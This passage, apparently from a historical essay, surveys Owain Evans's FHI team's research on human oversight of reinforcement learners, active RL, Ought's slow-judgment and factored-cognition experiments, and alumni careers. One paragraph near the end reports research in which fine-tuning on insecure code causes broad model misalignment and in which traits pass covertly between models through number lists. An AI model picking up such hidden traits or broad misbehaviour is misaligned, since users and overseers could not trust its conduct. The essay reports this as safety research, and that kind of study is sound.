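Researchers outside the team soon tried the last of these. In *Improving Safety in Reinforcement Learning Using Model-Based Architectures and Human Intervention* (2019), Prakash, Khatwani and colleagues had an agent learn to predict the results of its actions and plan with those predictions before switching to ordinary RL. A human oversaw the first 1,000 steps, then a Blocker took over. The agent caused 7 catastrophes in one small grid world and 22 in another, compared with 54 and 157 for an ordinary RL agent that also had a Blocker. Some catastrophes remained partly because the researchers deliberately used Blockers that were not yet fully accurate.

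### Paying for feedback

Evans's team also studied when an agent should ask for feedback. *Active Reinforcement Learning* (Krueger, Evans and colleagues, 2020), first presented at a workshop in 2016, describes an agent that sees its reward only if it accepts a fixed penalty. Rewards it doesn't look at still count towards its total.

In the simplest case, the agent chooses repeatedly between slot machines with unknown payouts. The best strategy is to pay to see the payouts for a while and then stop for good, because once the agent stops, it learns nothing more and has less and less time to use new information. Deciding when to stop is hard. A single look rarely changes which machine seems best, so an agent that considers only the next look will stop too soon. Krueger and colleagues proposed estimating how many looks it would take to change the agent's choice of machine, and comparing their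 total cost with the expected loss from committing now. This rule never quite beat the best alternative in their tests, but it was more robust to changes in the cost.

With longer tasks, the agent also has to decide in which states to observe the reward. Every chess game starts from the same position, so learning the reward there can't improve a program's play. Methods that estimated the value of observing each state separately did better in a world with many unavoidable states but worse in a simple chain of states. When the penalty for observing was high, an agent that never observed the reward did remarkably well in the chain. Krueger and colleagues warned against treating these small experiments as a rigorous comparison.

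Schulze and Evans (2018), in *Active Reinforcement Learning with Monte-Carlo Tree Search*, had the agent plan ahead by simulating possible futures. In their example of a medical trial, doctors charge £5,000 to evaluate each additional patient, and at some point another evaluation is no longer worth the money. The usual exploration methods can't find that point. Many of them guess the rewards and then act as if the guess were true, which leaves the agent no reason to pay to see the rewards.

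An existing planning algorithm also failed, because the agents in its simulated futures gave up reward for information and then made no use of it. Getting information therefore never seemed worthwhile, and the real agent almost never did it. Schulze and Evans fixed this by letting the simulated agents learn as well. On 25 small random problems, their method earned an average of 60.2, against 55.7 for a simple rule that gives up reward for information the first few times it tries each action. On the hardest problem in their comparison, their method ran the same number of simulations despite having many more possible futures to consider, and it earned only 32.9 against the simple rule's 42.9.

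Neither paper solves HIRL's problem of deciding when to call the human. In their setting, an agent that fails to query a useful reward loses some of its score. In HIRL, if the agent fails to call the human before a catastrophic action, the catastrophe happens, so the method for deciding when to call must not miss any.

### Dangers in unfamiliar places

In *Generalizing from a few environments in safety-critical reinforcement learning*, Kenton, Filos and colleagues (2019) tested how agents behave after training. They let agents make mistakes in a limited number of simulated environments, then gave each agent one attempt at environments it had never seen, which had the same kind of dangers in different places.

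The first environments were five-by-five grids with one goal and one square of lava. A standard agent could perform perfectly on its training grids and still step into lava on new ones, even after training on 1,000 grids. Averaging the outputs of nine separately trained agents reduced these catastrophes, as did adding a classifier similar to HIRL's Blocker. The classifier learned from catastrophes in the simulator and needed no human. But it was sometimes too cautious, and with more than 100 training grids, an agent with the classifier reached the goal less often than one without it.

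The second test used CoinRun, a game in which the agent jumps over lava to reach a coin. Combining five agents made no significant difference. The researchers suspected this was because the danger comes later in CoinRun. In the grids, the agent falls into lava one step after the wrong move, but in CoinRun it lands in it several steps after a bad jump and can't change course in mid-air.

They then tested whether the agent could at least tell when to call for help. The five agents' estimates of how well the game was going helped predict catastrophes, and taking into account how much the estimates disagreed made the predictions more accurate. The improvement was clearest for agents trained on only ten levels and for catastrophes one step away, and smaller for catastrophes ten steps away. By the time the warning is clearest, the agent is usually already in the air and a human could not help.

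### Interventions in robot learning, 2025–2026

Human intervention is now a common way to train physical robots. In *Data-Efficient Learning from Human Interventions for Mobile Robots* (2025), which cites both Abel and colleagues and HIRL, Peng, Liu and Zhou trained a delivery robot and a four-legged robot in about 15 minutes each. A person with a joystick took over whenever a robot was about to go wrong, and the whole process took about seven minutes of supervision. In a corridor, the trained robot passed a moving person without trouble in 90% of 20 trials and a fixed obstacle in 85%. A robot that had only copied human driving succeeded in 45% and 50%, respectively.

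Minutes of supervision are enough partly because the robot learns more from each intervention. HIRL's Blocker learned from yes-or-no labels, and its agent learned from a penalty. Peng and colleagues' robot also learns from what the person does instead. In *Res-HIL* (2026), a method for training robot hands, the timing of an intervention also affects the reward.

The human's time is still a limit. Liu et al. (2026) describe a "human bottleneck" in *One Demonstration Is Enough for Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning*, where tiredness, slow reactions and cost limit how long training can last. Several groups have therefore automated much of the overseer's work, as HIRL did with the Blocker. In *UniIntervene*, Deng, Gao and colleagues (2026) trained a system to detect when a robot is making no progress and return it to a more promising position, which reduced human interventions by 57%.

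Its successor, *UniIntervene++* (Lin, Deng and colleagues, 2026), adjusts the amount of help as the robot improves. In tests on five tasks, including folding a towel and plugging in a USB connector, a person controlled the robot for 0.77% of training steps, compared with 54% under HIL-SERL, an established method that relies on a human operator. The robot also succeeded in about 90% of attempts, compared with 84% under HIL-SERL. But the 0.77% excludes time spent watching, and the person remained available as a safety override.

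Another of the 2017 proposals was for the agent to ask for help. *Robot-Gated Interactive Imitation Learning with Adaptive Intervention Mechanism* (2025) describes an agent that does this and soon matches the results of training under continuous oversight. The expert in that comparison was a program, so the test does not show how well a person would respond to its requests.

HIRL also assumed that the overseer's decisions were right. *ROVE* (2026) treats human interventions on humanoid robots as a mixture of good and bad, because such complex machines are hard to control remotely. In *Training in Deployment* (2026), people still take over when necessary after the robots have started work, and the robots keep learning from these interventions.

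Training without a single catastrophe is still out of reach. Lin and colleagues needed human takeovers mainly at the start, when the untrained robot could get into unsafe states. *HiL-ResRL* (2026) gives the operator an emergency reset for dangerous situations that no correction can fix. Most of this work uses intervention to speed up learning and measures the robot's success rate and how much help it needs, whereas Saunders and colleagues counted every catastrophe.

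## The work with Ought, and what people did next

The team's earlier methods relied on what people do in the moment. To infer preferences from people's choices, the team had to model the errors behind those choices, and the overseer in Pong had less than a second for each decision. The work with Ought focused instead on the judgment a person would reach after long thought. *Predicting Slow Judgment*, Evans's slides for a 2017 workshop talk, described an agent that takes whichever action a person would approve of most after reasoning at length, running experiments and consulting experts.

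This removes much of the need for a theory of human error, because people can correct many of their own mistakes if they have time. It still assumes that long thought brings people closer to what they really want, and Armstrong and Mindermann argued that somebody has to supply an assumption of this kind. It also takes a lot of people's time. Evans, Stuhlmüller and colleagues (2018), in *Predicting Human Deliberative Judgments with Machine Learning*, give the example of a student looking for a good video lecture. Clicks and likes are plentiful, but they mostly record first impressions. The student would rather have the verdict of someone who had checked the lecture's sources, but if that takes five hours, nobody can collect millions of such verdicts.

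### Predicting slow judgments from quick ones

Evans and colleagues proposed collecting many quick judgments and a few slow ones, then training a model to predict the slow ones from both. No existing dataset recorded the same person's quick and slow answers to the same question, so they built one from two tasks.

In the first task, Fermi comparisons, people estimated the probability that one quantity was smaller than another, for instance that a blue whale weighs less than 50,000 kg, without looking anything up. In the second, they estimated the probability that a statement by an American politician or journalist was true, and could search the web. The correct answers came from PolitiFact, a fact-checking organisation.

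Each person answered every question three times. For Fermi comparisons, they had 15 seconds to give a quick answer, another 60 to revise it and another 180 to give a final, slow one. For political statements, the periods were 30, 90 and 360 seconds. A "slow" judgment therefore took at most about four minutes for a Fermi comparison and eight for a political statement, far less than five hours of fact-checking.

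| | Fermi comparisons | Political statements |
|---|---|---|
| Judgments | 18,577 | 7,974 |
| People | 619 | 594 |
| Questions | 2,379 | 1,769 |
| Median questions per person | 5 | 5 |

The participants were volunteers recruited through social media. A pilot on Mechanical Turk had gone badly because the researchers could not find a way to pay workers that discouraged them both from answering 50% to everything and from looking up the answers to the Fermi questions.

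The researchers then hid some of the slow judgments from the models during training, to imitate a project that could collect only a few. In the most severe version, the training data included slow judgments for just 3% of the person-question pairs. The score was the average squared difference between the predicted and actual slow judgments, so lower is better.

| Method | Fermi, all slow judgments | Fermi, 3% | Political, all | Political, 3% |
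|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always predict 50% | 0.138 | 0.138 | 0.137 | 0.137 |
| Neural network | 0.136 | 0.138 | 0.130 | 0.129 |
| Matching people with similar answers (SVD) | 0.102 | 0.112 | 0.124 | 0.127 |
| Regression on everyone's answers to the question | 0.098 | 0.114 | 0.123 | 0.127 |
| Average answer, given the truth | 0.111 | 0.111 | 0.112 | 0.112 |

On the Fermi task, the regression's predictions were typically off by about 31 percentage points, compared with 37 for always predicting 50%. With only 3% of the slow judgments, it kept about 60% of its improvement in squared error. This looks encouraging for the basic idea, but quick and slow answers were more alike than the researchers had hoped, and a slow answer is easy to predict from a quick one when the person barely changes their mind.

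The regression also had no data to use for a question that nobody had answered before, because it pooled all the answers to each question and ignored both the question's wording and who had answered it. Since such a crude method did so well, Evans and colleagues suspected that the data contained little that more sophisticated methods could use. Most people had answered too few questions for anyone to tell skill from luck, and the best two-thirds of them might all have been equally good. There were also fewer than 2,500 questions per task, so the language models they tried tended to memorise the training examples.

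The last row of the table comes from a model that was given the correct label for each statement, true or false, and predicted the average answer to statements with that label. It beat every other method on political statements, so better knowledge of the world would have helped. But knowing the truth isn't enough, because people hedge and make mistakes. A model that predicted everyone would be right and fully certain scored 0.242 on political statements, far worse than always predicting 50%.

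Evans and colleagues concluded that their dataset had "serious limitations" and was unlikely to be a good test of the idea. They recommended using tasks that reward longer thought, collecting more answers from each person, and asking for richer answers than a single probability. Both tasks in the dataset had factual answers, so neither measured what people *want* after reflection. A third task, which asked researchers how useful they found particular machine-learning papers for their own work, would have come closer, but too few volunteers took part.

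### Splitting up the thinking

They also suggested recording the steps people take while they deliberate. Factored cognition goes further and gives each step to a different person or model. If that works, many short pieces of work can produce the same result as one person thinking for five hours.

Paul Christiano proposed iterated distillation and amplification (IDA), which turns this into a way of training a model. *Machine Learning Projects for Iterated Distillation and Amplification* (Evans, Saunders and Stuhlmüller, 2019) explains IDA using multiplication. In its example, a model can already add, multiply single digits and multiply by ten, and people have shown it how to split larger problems.

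1. *Amplification.* To find 8 × 19, the model splits it into 8 × 10 and 8 × 9, answers each and adds 80 and 72 to get 152. This takes several calls to the model.
2. *Distillation.* The researchers train the model on many results like this one, until it can answer 8 × 19 in a single call.
3. *Repetition.* The model can now find 84 × 19 by taking 8 × 19, multiplying by ten and adding 4 × 19, which gives 1,520 + 76 = 1,596. The researchers train it on those results too, and so on to larger numbers.

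People only have to answer easy problems and give examples of how to split hard ones. This matters for safety if AI systems take on tasks that people can neither do nor judge. The earlier study is also relevant to distillation because, according to Ought's *Predicting Slow Judgments*, training a fast model to predict the result of a slow process is, in the early rounds, much the same problem as predicting a person's slow judgments.

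Evans and colleagues used multiplication only as an illustration, and they explained how the scheme could fail. A small neural network can't learn to multiply large numbers in one call, however it is trained. The model also learns from its own answers, so mistakes in one round can spoil the next. And the scheme assumes that people can split every hard task into slightly easier ones. The only working version at the time came from Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*. In one of their tests, finding the shortest path through a network, a model that had seen answers only to the smallest problems did nearly as well as one trained on answers to problems of every size.

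Evans, Saunders and Stuhlmüller proposed three projects to take this further:

- **School mathematics.** An ordinary model had scored 76% on a set of algebra, calculus and probability questions, but 50% on questions with quantities outside the range it had trained on. Splitting each question into parts might narrow that gap.
- **Computer programs.** Programs already break tasks into smaller ones, so a model could learn from a record of their steps. It might then compress a long calculation into one quick guess, although the guess would be least reliable on unfamiliar inputs.
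- **Deciding how long to think.** After IDA training, a model can either answer at once or split the problem up and answer more slowly. It could learn to choose, for example by taking the slow route whenever it was unsure of its quick answer.

The three were not working on any of these projects as of June 2019 and hoped others would take them up. The report contains no experiments.

### Judging an argument one step at a time

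Meanwhile, Ought was testing factored cognition with people in place of models. In *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time*, Ought (2020) asked whether a group could tell true claims from false ones when each member saw only a fragment of the argument. Saunders, Evans and Stuhlmüller were among the six authors.

An expert read a film review by Roger Ebert and wrote a claim about it that was almost certainly true or almost certainly false, for example that the film takes a progressive view of gender relations. The expert then made the best case for the claim, using subclaims supported by short quotations. A second expert added quotations that undermined it. Each judge saw only one step, such as a subclaim and its quotations, and estimated how likely it was to hold. The group accepted a claim only if every step passed.

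Judges who saw a claim with no argument did no better than chance. With the full two-level argument, judges as a group accepted 10 of 24 true claims and 1 of 25 false ones, an accuracy of 69%. Accuracy was 65% with simpler arguments, in which quotations supported the claim directly. Ought could not tell whether the extra level had helped.

These figures overstate accuracy, because the researchers chose the rule for combining estimates after seeing the data. The rule that produced the 69% figure took almost the lowest estimate anyone had given for each step and rejected the step if that estimate was below 23%, so one sceptical judge could get an argument rejected. When the researchers used the median estimate and required 75%, accuracy fell to 55%. Judges often disagreed widely about the same step.

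The mistakes are more informative than the scores. One false claim was that a film features high-school activists. The supporting quotations called them "rich kids" and "brats", which suggested teenagers, but the full review showed that they were older and that one had finished college. No short quotation could correct this impression, and the rules did not allow the second expert to explain it in other words. The researchers examined nine cases in which judges accepted a false claim, and in eight of them the judges had overlooked missing evidence. This is a problem for factored cognition generally, because a person who sees only a fragment cannot easily notice what has been left out. Ought thought that written rebuttals and larger arguments would help, but had not tried them.

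The claims were also easy to argue about in this format, because Ought's own staff wrote them knowing the purpose of the experiment and chose ones that suited a two-level argument. The result is modest evidence that the method can work on short texts, but little evidence of whether it works on long or technical ones.

### Where people went

Ought itself moved from this kind of experiment to forecasting tools and then to Elicit, an AI research assistant. In September 2023, Ought (2023) announced that it had sold its intellectual property to a new company, also called Elicit, and transferred most of its staff there. Evans, Christiano and Owen Cotton-Barratt were the three board members who approved the sale. Stuhlmüller is a co-founder and the chief executive of the new company, according to Elicit's *Our team* page.

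While still at Oxford, Evans co-wrote *TruthfulQA* (2021), a test of whether language models repeat common human misconceptions. Larger models did worse on it. His best-known work at Truthful AI is on how fine-tuning, or further training, changes a language model. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) found that training a model to write insecure code also made it behave badly in ways unrelated to coding, an effect known as emergent misalignment. Evans also co-wrote the work on subliminal learning, in which one model passes a trait to another through seemingly unrelated data, such as lists of numbers. *Nature* published the emergent misalignment paper in January 2026 and the subliminal learning paper in April.

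Evans keeps a list of former mentees and their jobs on his website. The table compares the September 2025 version of the list with one from about 2024. Some of these people may have changed jobs since.

| Person | Began with Evans | About 2024 | September 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| David Krueger | 2016 | Lecturer, Cambridge | Assistant professor, Mila (an AI institute in Montreal) |
| Daniel Filan | 2016 | PhD student, Berkeley | Senior research manager, MATS (a training programme in AI safety) |
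| William Saunders | 2017 | OpenAI, alignment team | Anthropic, alignment science |
| Girish Sastry | 2017 | OpenAI, policy team | Independent researcher |
| Chris Cundy | 2017 | PhD student, Stanford | Research scientist, FAR AI (a safety non-profit) |
| Ryan Carey | 2017 | PhD student, Oxford, and FHI researcher | Optiver (a trading firm) |
| Zachary Kenton | 2018 | DeepMind, AI safety | Staff research scientist, Google DeepMind |
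| Tom McGrath | 2018 | DeepMind, AI safety | Co-founder and chief scientist, Goodfire (an interpretability company) |

Most of the people on the team were still working on AI in 2025, several at organisations that build or study the most advanced systems. It is hard to know how much of this was due to the team, because people who apply for an internship in AI safety usually want to work in the field already, and many of the team's members spent only a few months with Evans.

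No lasting successor team formed at FHI. The freeze on hiring and fundraising from 2020 made one very difficult, but it did not break up the original team, since most of the interns had already left and Evans had joined Ought in 2019. His list of mentees has none for 2019 or 2020 but several who started in 2021 or 2022, so he could still mentor people during the freeze.

### What they took with them

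Ought is the clearest case of people continuing the same method. In July 2020 Evans and Ben Goldhaber published another test of factored cognition, an experiment in which people solved mathematics problems by relay. Stuhlmüller and Jungwon Byun, who co-founded Elicit, argued in 2022 for supervising the steps an AI system takes instead of only its results. Elicit's product uses some of this approach. When the company launched, it described software that finds papers, extracts the important information and organises it into concepts, which divides a researcher's work into parts that a person can check. However, Elicit is a commercial tool, and its success would not show that factored cognition makes powerful AI safe.

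Evans's later work mostly returns to old questions with new methods. In 2016 the worry was that a program learning from a smoker's choices would mistake a bad habit for a preference. *TruthfulQA* tests for a similar failure in language models, which learn from human writing and can pick up its errors along with its facts. His work on emergent misalignment is less closely related, but like the team's 2019 experiments on lava grids, it examines how a system trained in a few situations behaves in others. None of this work uses the team's models of hyperbolic discounting or its Blocker.

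For most of the others, the only link that can be shown between the team's research and the later work is that the same person did both. Saunders went from blocking an Atari agent's mistakes to alignment research at two leading AI companies. Something from the first job was probably useful in the second, but a job title can't show what it was. Carey's move to a trading firm didn't continue the team's research in any sense.

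### Who can claim RL from human feedback

FHI sometimes gets part of the credit for RL from human feedback, a method in which developers train language models on people's comparisons of the models' answers. The claim rests mainly on Jan Leike, who wrote *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017) with five others. The paper showed that people could train an agent by repeatedly choosing the better of two short clips of its behaviour. By then Leike worked at DeepMind and was only an associate of FHI. Christiano, the first author, was at OpenAI. Neither Evans nor any of his interns was an author.

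Leike had worked with the team a year earlier on the paper about agents that accept a penalty to see their rewards. Both papers treat feedback as scarce, but the agents in the earlier paper can observe the true reward, while the system in the 2017 paper has to learn a reward function from people's comparisons. Developers later applied this method to language models.

Christiano's connection with the team doesn't strengthen the claim either. By May 2018 he and Evans were both on Ought's board, but the best-documented influence between them is that Evans's team took up Christiano's idea of IDA. FHI can fairly say that one of its associates helped to develop RL from human feedback. Evans's team worked on related problems at the same time but did not invent the method.
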